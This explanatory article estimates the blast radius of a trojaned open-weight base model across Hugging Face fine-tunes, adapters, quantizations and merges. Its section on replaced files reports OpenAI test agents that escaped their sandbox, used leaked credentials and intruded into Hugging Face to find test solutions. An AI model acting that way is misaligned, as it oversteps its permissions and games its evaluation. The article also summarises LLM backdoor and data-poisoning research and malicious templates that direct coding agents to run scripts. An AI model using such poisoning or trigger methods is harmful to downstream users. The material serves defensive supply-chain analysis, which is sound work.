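# Blast radius of a compromised base model on Hugging Face

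## How models descend from one another, and what "reach" means

The blast radius of a compromised base model is the extent of the harm that one tampered AI model can do through the models and applications built from it. Security engineers use "blast radius" for everything an attacker can affect after taking over a single component. The term applies to AI because few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most developers alter a model that someone else has released and often publish the result, which others then alter. If an attacker has hidden malicious behaviour in the original model, some of the later models may well have it too, and their developers will have no easy way of noticing.

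### Weights, checkpoints and Hugging Face

A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs become useful. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is a checkpoint with roughly eight billion weights in Meta's Llama family of models. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the running model. Others publish them, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download. If something goes wrong with a private model, its owner can patch it or take it offline, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies of open weights they already have. The paper gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had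 over three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

Those downloads came from Hugging Face, the largest model hub: a website where people upload, find and download models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models there. The hub has grown a good deal since. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned every public model repository on it on 26 November 2026, and there were 3,273,389. A repository is a folder of files with a descriptive page on top, usually for one model. (The match is loose. Some repositories hold several versions of the same weights, and some hold only a few megabytes that are useless without another repository.)

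Models and the models made from them form a family tree. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) formally describes this tree as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a model, each arrow is an operation that transformed one model's weights into another's, and no chain of arrows loops back to its start. One of the trees that Laufer and colleagues drew begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 language model, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen of these were direct children, made up of five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations (both terms are explained below). Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, so the other 128 descendants all came from IBM's model through one of those two.

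### The four operations

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it took another model's weights and then went through more training, quantization or merging. Sharing an architecture or some code is not enough. This is the right test for tracing a trojan, because a trojan sits in the weights. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the parent in a field called base_model, and the site classifies the link as finetune, adapter, quantized or merge, according to its *Model Cards* documentation. Many uploaders leave the field empty, but these four kinds are a sound list of what people do to weights.

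**Full fine-tuning** continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples and can change every weight. It produces a complete checkpoint that is as large as its parent and runs without it. The weights usually end up close to their starting values, so the new model keeps much of what the parent could do, whether or not it is wanted.

**Adapter training** leaves the base model's weights frozen and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds a change ΔW to this matrix, but stores ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, for instance one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Together, these two contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

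An adapter's repository usually leaves out the base model, because the base does not change. One example in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* has 6.3 megabytes of weights and a small configuration file. At run time, the loading software reads the base's name from the configuration file, fetches that model and attaches the adapter to it, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide. So if the base has a trojan, a search of the adapter's repository will not find it, but the model that a user runs will still include all the trojaned weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an adapter needs the exact checkpoint it was trained on, and that its behaviour on any other version is undefined.

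A developer can also fold an adapter into its base by computing W + ΔW and saving the sum as an ordinary full model. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes doing this after each level of training. The researchers expanded a 4-bit coding model to 16 bits, added the adapter, saved the result and compressed it again for the next level, which introduced a relative error of roughly 0.1–0.3% each time. They call this step merging, a common but confusing term for it, because only one parent model is involved. Since the step can be repeated, a single arrow in a family tree can stand for several rounds of alteration.

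**Quantization** stores a model's weights with fewer digits. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for a laptop. Each weight shifts slightly, to the nearest value the coarser scale allows, and the usual methods involve no further training. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that authors put quantized versions in a separate repository with a link to the original, so these versions show up as separate descendants. Others don't appear on the hub, because the software that loads a model can also quantize it on the spot, and people can quantize copies on private machines.

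**Merging**, in its main sense, combines the weights of two or more trained models into one without further training. The simplest method averages the weights number by number. The new model inherits from every source, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, and its base_model field should list them all. The term "family tree" is slightly inaccurate because merged models have more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues observe that without merges, no model would.

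Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, is a borderline case. The small model depends on the large one but does not inherit its weights, so it is not a derivative by the definition above.

### Trojans, triggers and malicious files

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model's weights and that appears only in response to a chosen cue, called the trigger. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses a square of white pixels as an example in its glossary of attacks. An image classifier works normally until the square appears in a picture, and then it returns the label the attacker picked. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, or something less visible.

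Researchers measure a trojan's strength by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. In one *MetaBackdoor* (2026) experiment, the trojan made a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's private instructions, when the input met a condition on its length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, classifying news articles, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model scored 91.55% on the news task, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

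An attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack works against one model. A survival rate is the probability that a new model still has a working trojan after one derivation step. Converting the first into the second requires a minimum attack success rate for counting a trojan as working. That trojan survived if the cut-off is 10%, but not if it is 50%. A low cut-off makes more sense wherever an attacker can try again, because five independent attempts with a 40% chance of success each have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

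Malicious code in a model's files is different from a trojan in its weights, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because security writers also use "trojan" for a kind of ordinary malware. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face whose files ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Düzgün found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them, in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. In two of them, the attacker had added a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that loading software ignores. The attackers had also tampered with chat templates, the short scripts that format a conversation as input for the model. One set of templates had a trigger phrase, so its outward behavior was much like that of a trojan in the weights.

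The resemblance ends when someone makes a derivative. Loading one of these files, fine-tuning the model and saving it writes a new file from the weights, without the appended program, which the loader never read. A poisoned chat template is more likely to reach the derivative, because developers tend to copy a model's text-handling files along with its weights, and outside GGUF those files usually include the template. How likely is still a guess, since Düzgün counted infected repositories and their downloads, not copies in derivatives. A trojan in the weights is passed on with them.

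Repair differs too. A tool called gguf-radar can strip out both the appended bytes and the bad template while leaving the weights unchanged. Removing a trojan from the weights requires finding it and then changing the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artifacts such as scripts and templates, whose behaviour a reader can work out from the contents, from "trained" artifacts such as checkpoints, whose behaviour can't be worked out by inspection alone. NIST warns that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but poisoned weights call for new methods.

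### Three different counts

A claim that one trojan "affects ten thousand models" could refer to any of three quantities, and they can differ by orders of magnitude.

The number of **all descendants** of the base is the easiest figure to obtain, since it requires only a family tree. It is an upper bound on how many models inherit the trojan, reached only if the trojan survives every step.

The number of **descendants in which the trojan still works** is smaller. Estimating it requires survival rates as well as a model tree, and those rates vary widely between operations and between trojans.

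Reach can also mean the number of **deployed systems in which someone could trigger the trojan**. A system counts only if it runs the model and the trigger can get into the model's input. If a company uses a trojaned model to sort incoming invoices, an attacker can put a trigger phrase in an invoice, but can't use a trigger that has to be in the system prompt. Filters around the model also affect the count, because they may block the malicious output before it does anything. The count can exceed the number of descendants, since one popular quantization might run in thousands of products even if most of its siblings run in none.

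Reach is the expected number of models, downloads or applications in which the trojan still works. "Expected" here means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### The formula, on a toy tree

On a tree without merges between relatives, exactly one path leads from the base to each descendant. The trojan works in a descendant only if it survived every step on that path. If the survival rate of each step is the probability that the trojan gets through, given that it worked in the parent, then the rates along the path multiply, and expected reach is the sum of these products:

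expected reach = sum over all descendants of (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the survival rates of the steps between the base and the descendant. If every rate is 1, the sum is the number of descendants. Multiplying each product by that descendant's downloads before summing counts downloads instead of models.

In this example with invented rates, a base model has six descendants. Three are direct children: a quantization (0.95), an adapter (0.9) and a fine-tune (0.5). The other three descend from the fine-tune. Two are quantizations (0.95 each), and one is a merge with a clean, unrelated model (0.4).

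| Descendant | Survival rates along the path | Probability that the trojan works |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization of the base | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adapter on the base | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tune of the base | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One quantization of the fine-tune | 0.5 × 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Another quantization of the fine-tune | 0.5 × 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Merge of the fine-tune with a clean model | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
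| **Expected reach** | | **3.5 of 6** |

The average of 3.5 is correct but describes the likely outcomes poorly, because half the descendants depend on the fine-tune. If the trojan did not survive in the fine-tune, its three children are also clean, regardless of their own rates, and expected reach drops to 1.85. If it did survive, expected reach is 5.15. Two or fewer descendants have a working trojan about half the time, five or six do about 43% of the time, and three or four do only 7% of the time. The standard deviation is 1.74. Treating the same six probabilities as independent would give 1.02, which greatly understates the spread.

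Steps near the root matter most for the same reason. Raising the fine-tune's rate from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.33 to expected reach, while raising the merge's rate by the same amount adds 0.05. In IBM's Granite tree, 128 of the 146 descendants trace back to two fine-tunes, so reach would depend mostly on what happened in those two training runs.

Multiplying a single average survival rate for each operation tends to understate reach on deep trees, because a trojan that has survived one fine-tune is probably one of the sturdier ones. Suppose trojans come in two equally common kinds, a sturdy kind that survives a fine-tune 90% of the time and a fragile kind that survives 10% of the time. Then 81% of the sturdy trojans and 1% of the fragile ones survive two fine-tunes, or 41% overall. Squaring the average rate of 50% gives only 25%.

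A trojan can also switch on in a descendant model, although the word "survival" implies that it can only weaken. In an experiment in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a tampered Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of zero, with or without the trigger. After quantization to 8 bits, the rate was 91.67% with the trigger and 72.5% without it, so the step had also damaged the model's general safety. To account for this kind of attack, the formula needs another term, the probability that a step activates a dormant trojan.

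### Merges with several tainted parents

The merge in the toy tree was simple because its other parent was clean. Real merges often combine related models, because averaging works only on weights of matching shape, and both parents may have inherited the trojan from the same base. Several paths then lead from the base to the merged model. Adding the products for each path counts the merged model more than once, and with enough paths the "probability" exceeds 1.

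The remedy is to set the probability that a merge keeps the trojan according to which parents have a working one. This probability is likely to be higher when both do. If the trojan is a change δ in the weights, averaging a trojaned model with a clean one halves δ, while averaging two models that both have δ preserves it. Suppose a merge keeps the trojan with probability 0.4 when one of its two parents has it and 0.9 when both do. Suppose also that the parents are the toy tree's fine-tune and its adapter, folded into the base at no loss. Both have the trojan with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and exactly one has it with probability 0.5. The merged model therefore has it with probability 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.605, about three times the 0.2 for the merge with a clean model.

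The 0.45 came from multiplying the two parents' probabilities, which is valid only because each parent descends from the base by a separate step. It would be wrong for two quantizations of the same fine-tune, since they tend to be tainted or clean together. For a large graph with many merges, simulation is the practical method. Each run starts at the base, picks at random whether the trojan survives each step in order of descent, and counts the tainted models. Repeating this thousands of times also gives the spread in that count, which the formula alone does not.

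### Package reach in npm

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) defined a quantity much like a model's reach for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, which are small pieces of code that other programs reuse. Its "package reach" is the set of all packages that depend on a given package, directly or through others. The paper's graph had 676,539 packages and about 4.5 million dependencies. In 2018 the average package reached about 230 others, and the top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086, or 20–25% of everything on npm.

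Package reach counts all descendants, with no survival rate. That is reasonable for npm, because code from a dependency arrives unaltered, its installation script runs on the user's machine, and npm gives it the same privileges as the rest of the application. In a model tree, nearly every step changes the weights, which may remove a trojan. The toy tree's base would have a reach of 6 by the npm definition, compared with an expected 3.5 when survival is included.

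Models also differ from npm packages in when they pick up changes. npm works out each package's dependencies at every installation, so a malicious release or a fix can reach dependents without any action by their maintainers, unless developers have locked the versions they use. Fine-tunes, quantizations and merges contain a copy of the base's weights from the day they were made, so later changes to the base do not affect them. But adapters behave more like npm packages, because the base is loaded each time someone loads the adapter.

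Zimmermann and colleagues also had to decide which links to count. In 2018 an attacker slipped malicious code into eslint-scope, a package that is part of a tool for developers. The standard definition of package reach excludes tools that programmers use only while writing a package, so it missed part of the attack's extent. When the researchers added direct links to such tools, eslint-scope's reach came to more than 100,000 packages. Anyone counting the descendants of a base model must similarly decide whether to include distilled students and copies that people quantize at home.

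## Establishing where the compromise entered and which models it exposes

The toy tree assumed that the trojan was in the base model from the day of its release. An attacker can also get in later, or somewhere else on the tree, and this changes which models are at risk before survival rates come into it at all. With the same six descendants and the same invented rates, moving the entry point gives these results:

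| Where the trojan enters | Descendants at risk | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, before release | All six | 3.5 |
| The base model, after all six exist | The adapter | 0.9 |
| The fine-tune, before its release | The fine-tune and its three children | 3.3 |
| One quantization of the fine-tune | That quantization | 1 |
| A fake copy of the base under a similar name | None | 0 |

Replacing the base's files after its descendants have been made affects only the adapter, because the other five have their own copies of the old weights. Tampering with the fine-tune is almost as useful to an attacker as tampering with the base (1 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.4 = 3.3), because the trojan doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. The fake has no descendants in this tree, but people can still download it, so its harm must be counted separately.

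### A trojan present at release

If the trojan was in the weights at release, every descendant is at risk. The publisher may have planted it, or may have unknowingly trained on data that someone else had tampered with. The second seems more likely for a model from a well-known company. Companies gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make the attack impractical against larger models because they train on more text.

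The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or part of one), and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary document, then a trigger, then random gibberish, so a model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They ran each configuration three times, which produced 72 models.

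The measure of the effect was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

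The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present.

These results don't show that 250 documents would put a useful trojan in a current base model. Models are easy to teach to write gibberish, and open models now often train on trillions of tokens, compared with 260 billion in the largest of these runs. Later training may also weaken the trojan. In another experiment, the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger, then kept training it on clean text, and the attack success rate slowly fell. But the results do remove one reason to think large base models are safer, which is that their huge training sets dilute the poison. The same few hundred poisoned web pages could also end up in several companies'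 training data, which would put the descendants of every base model trained on them at risk.

Which models are exposed also depends on the stage of training the attacker poisoned. Publishers often release a raw checkpoint, trained only on general text, and a chat version fine-tuned from it. Poison in the general text puts both models and their descendants at risk, while poison in the fine-tuning data exposes only the chat version and its descendants.

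A trojan of this kind is hard to find. The files are exactly the ones the publisher released, so their version history shows nothing unusual. Ordinary tests of the model's abilities are unlikely to include the trigger. Testing similar phrases doesn't help much either, since the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly kept refusing harmful requests when a phrase only resembled the trigger. The remaining options are to search the training data, if the publisher makes it available, or to probe the model for triggers.

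The evidence for this entry point comes from the laboratory. The evidence for the others includes real attacks on Hugging Face and its users, which involved stolen access in the July 2026 intrusion, malicious GGUF files that November and fake Qwen2 models that autumn. None of these attacks put a trojan in the weights of a widely used base model.

### Files replaced in an existing repository

A model repository on Hugging Face keeps a history of versions, called commits. Anyone with write access can add a commit that contains altered weights. Software that requests the model by name normally gets the latest version, so it will load the altered weights from then on.

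Anyone who downloads the model between the replacement and the clean-up without specifying a version is at risk. If a base model gains 20 direct derivatives a day and the bad files stay up for three days, at most about 60 new derivatives will have the trojan, plus any models later built on them, even if the base already had thousands of derivatives. Older adapters will also run on the bad weights during those three days.

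Version pinning protects developers from malicious files uploaded after the version they chose. A developer sets "revision" in the loading command to the identifier of one commit, and the software then always fetches that commit. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends pinning and, for sensitive uses, keeping a checked copy of the model in storage that the developer controls. Pinning does not protect against a trojan that was present at release, and a developer who pins a compromised commit will keep loading it even after the publisher restores the good files.

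An attacker first needs write access, and credentials sometimes leak. According to Dataconomy's *huggingface was hacked* (2024), Hugging Face detected unauthorised access that year to secrets belonging to Spaces, the apps users host on the site. It suspected the intruder had reached some of these secrets and revoked the authentication tokens among them.

A much deeper intrusion followed in July 2026, carried out by AI agents that OpenAI was testing with some of the usual safeguards off. The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit known security flaws. Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. They broke out of their closed environment and looked for the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

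According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access and passed the credentials to other agents. Over the next three days, agents used specially made datasets to run commands on 41 of the machines that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

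The agents could have altered files in any model repository that those 14 accounts could write to, because this requires only a valid credential. Agents did use exposed credentials to create a new repository and publish a dataset. It is less clear whether they could have altered models elsewhere on the hub. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, which draws on Hugging Face's own reconstruction, reports that network restrictions blocked the agents' attempts to connect to the hub's main database. But OpenAI reports that one agent forged an access token from Hugging Face's own signing material and used it to download a private file from a user's account. The download does not prove that the agent could also have changed the user's files, but it is reason for concern.

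Agents also modified one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request was closed without being merged, and the change never reached the live site. This was potentially more serious than the 14 credentials because a change to the hub's software might have affected far more than a few accounts.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said that the company had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The intrusion had ended only three days earlier, and the company was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data. It published a full technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A summary of that timeline, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident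 in Plain English*, notes that the agents obtained write permissions, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit or package that had shipped through its software supply chain. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the only customer assets accessed were test solutions in five datasets.

The agents appear to have been able to alter some model files, but Hugging Face found none that they had altered. They were trying to get test answers, and a trojan would not have helped with that. An attacker trying to plant a trojan could have started from the same 14 credentials.

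Replaced files are easier to detect and date than a trojan present at release. The version history normally shows when a new weight file was added, and the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, will differ from the hash of any copy downloaded before the replacement. If the attacker used a stolen credential, the commit will carry the real owner's name, so the owner has to say whether it is genuine. Working out which derivatives came from the bad version is harder. A fine-tune's upload date shows only the latest time its maker could have downloaded the base, so a model uploaded a week after the replacement may come from a copy downloaded months before.

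### A compromised repackager

Many people download a quantized copy of a model from a repackager instead of the original publisher. A repackager is an account that republishes other people's models in smaller or more convenient formats. If an attacker takes over such an account or creates one, the base model and its other descendants stay clean. The attack exposes people who download from that account after the bad files go up, and anyone who builds on its copies. In the toy tree, this affected one model out of six, though that one may be the most heavily used.

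The malicious files that Düzgün found in November 2026 are the closest real example. An account called Mir2k had published two models with a Windows program hidden in the files, named as if they were GGUF versions of existing models. One was supposedly a Qwen3.5-9B with its refusals removed. The account seems to have been malicious from the start, not hijacked. Hiding a program this way would not work in safetensors, another common format, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes.

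Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with the hidden program already included, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Nothing prompted users to run the program until 26 November, when Mir2k rewrote both chat templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command that would start it if the user ran the command. Someone who tried either model on 25 November would have seen it behave normally. Pinning that day's version would have kept out the new template but left the program on the user's disk.

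ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) breaks down the 2,428 downloads. The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458, and three models from another account, timdedid, had the other 482. The timdedid models' templates contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script when the user typed a very common phrase. There could be far fewer victims than downloads, because one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

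The scan found only five malicious repositories among 226,310 GGUF repositories, about one in 45,000. But the detection tool checks for poisoned templates and hidden bytes, so it would have missed a GGUF file with a trojan in its weights.

The figure of 2,428 also covers only one website. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files still available on 29 November from Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, although Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify the file without downloading it because its published hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis.

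Hashes can find exact copies of a model but not its derivatives, since quantizing or fine-tuning produces a different file. To check a repackaged model for a trojan in its weights, an investigator has to compare it with the original. Simple quantization should change each weight by at most half a rounding step, so larger differences point to tampering or a more elaborate quantization method. Smaller differences do not completely rule out tampering, because an attacker might build a trojan by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down.

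### Look-alike and re-registered names

An attacker can get people to load a fake model under a familiar name without changing the real model or its derivatives. Only people who load that name after the fake is uploaded are at risk.

The simplest form of compromise is a look-alike repository. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, in a campaign that began in September 2026. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Together they were downloaded more than 32,000 times, and a single repository accounted for 28,412 of those downloads. That repository contained no neural network, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer if the user had allowed the loading software to execute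 code supplied with the model. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag it. After Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

The researchers warned that downloads are not the same as infected servers, and the attacker's earnings were modest, at about $5,000 in the main wallet. Download counts also don't show how many models were derived from a repository. The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads but contained no weights to build on.

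A smaller case followed on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog found a supposed fine-tune of Llama 3.2 whose files were a credential-stealing program built by an AI agent. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Re-registered names are harder to guard against because the user has chosen and typed the right name. A model's address on Hugging Face is an account name followed by a model name. Unit 42 found that when a publisher deletes its account, the account name becomes available again. An attacker can register it, create a model with the original model's name and wait for existing software to load it.

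How easily users notice this depends on what the publisher did before leaving. If the models were deleted with the account, software that relied on them stops working, which gives its users some warning. If the publisher first transferred the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, and the software keeps working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same software loads the attacker's model without interruption.

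Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose original publisher accounts no longer existed. For one model on each service, the researchers registered the abandoned account name and uploaded a replacement containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the model, the code ran and gave them access to the environment hosting it. They then removed the code. Google now checks its catalogue every day for models whose publisher accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models under names that anybody could claim.

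The test used malicious code, but the method would work equally well for a trojan. An attacker with a copy of the original weights could add a trojan and upload the result under the old name. Existing adapters would probably still work with the altered model, since its weights would have the same shape and nearly the same values. Pinning helps here too, because a commit's identifier depends on its contents, so a request for the pinned version either fails or returns the original files.

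An investigator can spot a re-registered name by checking whether the account is newer than the model it supposedly published, and by comparing the file's hash with that of an older copy. These checks also matter when drawing the family tree, because derivatives of the original model still list the old address in their base_model field. A tree built from these names alone would place them under the attacker's repository, even though their weights came from the genuine model.

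## Drawing the family tree and repairing its missing links

Once the compromised checkpoint is identified, an investigator needs a list of its descendants. Hugging Face lists the models derived from a given base, but only those whose uploaders named that base in the base_model field. A model without that link is left out, along with everything built on it. The investigator therefore has to collect the declared links, then find the missing ones from other evidence.

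### Collecting the declared links

1. Download the metadata of every public model. The hub's API, the interface through which programs query the site, returns at most 1,000 models per request, so a program has to go through the list page by page. Laufer and colleagues collected their data this way, and the metadata took up about 500 megabytes. Adding the text of every model card, the descriptive page that accompanies a model, brought the total to around 10 gigabytes.
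2. Read each model's parents from its tags. A tag that begins with "base_model:finetune:", for example, ends with the parent's name. If a model has no such tag, the name may still appear elsewhere. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, look next in the adapter's configuration and then in the metadata of the model card.
3. Record which operation each link stands for. Hugging Face infers the type unless the uploader sets it. The labels contain mistakes: Horwitz and colleagues found models wrongly labelled as quantized and quantized models without the label. They recommend checking the number format of the stored weights instead.
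4. Remove impossible links, such as a model that names itself as its parent. Wei and colleagues also removed links whose type they could not determine. A blast-radius estimate should keep those, because the child still has its parent's weights.
5. Follow the links outward from the compromised checkpoint. Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025), in *HuggingGraph*, use breadth-first search, which lists the checkpoint's children, then their children, and so on, skipping any model already on the list.

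On 3 February 2026 the hub had 2,556,240 models, and Wei and colleagues found usable links for 750,495 of them.

### Adapters, merges and dates

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts adapters as fine-tunes because adapter training is a kind of fine-tuning. When tracing a trojan, it is better to separate the two, because an adapter leaves the base's weights, and any trojan in them, intact. Wei and colleagues counted 270,177 adapters and 243,502 fine-tunes, so combining them would blur the distinction for about half a million models.

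A blast-radius estimate should include merges, because leaving them out would lose real descendants. Laufer and colleagues excluded them when they compared the traits of related models. Counting paths instead of models would inflate the estimate. Chen and colleagues found 1,008,871 chains of descent among only 566,022 linked models. Merges were the most common operation in 48.5% of those chains, although they made up just 2.4% of derived models. A merge with three parents from the same family can appear in three chains, and so can every model built on it. An investigator should count each descendant once but keep every link to its parents.

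The date matters because the hub changes daily. Between 25 June and 15 July 2025, Rahman and colleagues recorded about 3,843 new models and 779 deletions a day. Deletions break the tree when they remove models that others derive from. Over 17 weekly snapshots, Chen and colleagues found that an average of 127 models with derivatives disappeared each week, leaving 528 downstream models untraceable. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models named as parents no longer existed. One of them, runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5, had 3,038 broken references, so the researchers added a stand-in for it to the graph by hand.

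An investigator can do the same for any deleted parent, because deleting a model leaves the copies of its weights in its derivatives intact. It makes sense to freeze the family tree as it stands on the day of the investigation and add older snapshots that still show the deleted models. Creation dates are reliable only from 2 March 2022, when the hub began recording them. Laufer and colleagues note that every older model has that date.

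### How the published maps differ

| Map | Date of data | Models covered | Adapters | Source of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | March 2025 | About 1.3 million | Separate | base_model field, with some gaps filled by hand |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 June 2025 | 1,817,398 | Counted as fine-tunes | Model card metadata |
| Rahman and colleagues | 30 June 2025 | About 1.8 million | Separate | Metadata, listing pages and card text |
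| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million | Separate | Tags |
| Wei and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 2,556,240 | Separate | Tags, then adapter configuration and card fields |

Horwitz and colleagues describe their graph, the Model Atlas, in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025). The graph's date comes from a copy of their data whose last entries are from 11 March. They filled in missing parents by inspecting the 800 largest groups of connected models. Rahman and colleagues' graph, HuggingGraph, also includes 68,634 training datasets. If the attacker poisoned a dataset, the same search can start from that dataset and list the models trained on it.

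The maps roughly agree on the share of models with any links. Chen and colleagues found 540,838 derived models, and 31% of all models on the hub were either derived from another model or a parent of one. Seven months later, Wei and colleagues found 29%. The unlinked majority includes both models trained from scratch and derivatives whose uploaders named no parent. It accounted for only about 12% of downloads in Chen and colleagues' data.

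The maps can disagree badly about individual base models. HuggingGraph, by Rahman and colleagues, lists 7,544 descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, while Chen and colleagues, with data from five days earlier, put 13,725 models in its family. HuggingGraph's count is lower even though Rahman and colleagues searched more places for links, perhaps partly because they collected only the beginning of some long lists. In their table of datasets, several counts of derived models are exactly 300, which looks like a cut-off. Qwen1.5-0.5B, which had 32,497 direct children according to Chen and colleagues, is also missing from HuggingGraph's ten largest base models. Before relying on any map, an investigator should compare its count of a model's direct children with the hub's own listing.

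### How many links are missing

Chen and colleagues measured the quality of declared links by hand. They drew a random sample of 378 models from the 24,686 text-generation models in the top 10% by downloads. Two of the researchers independently looked up each model's origins in official documentation and code repositories, and a third settled disagreements.

Uploaders had declared a parent for 177 of the 378 models, and 172 of these declarations were correct, a precision of 97.2%. Of the 201 models with no declared parent, 79 were derived from another model. The sample therefore contained 251 derivatives with either a correct link or none. Of these, 172 had a correct link, a recall of 68.5%, and nearly a third had no link.

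Some of the mistakes may not affect a count of descendants. All five were links of the fine-tune type, and one mislabelled model that the researchers describe, mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B, is linked to the right parent. It is a copy of Qwen3-0.6B converted to another file format, but it is wrongly labelled a fine-tune. It belongs in the family tree, but converting the format involves no training, so an estimate that gave it a fine-tune's survival rate would probably be too low.

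Some links are missing or mislabelled because Hugging Face has no link type for format conversions. Others are missing because publishers forget to name the parent model. Google's gemma-2b-it, the chat version of gemma-2b, names no parent, so a search starting from gemma-2b misses it and everything made from it.

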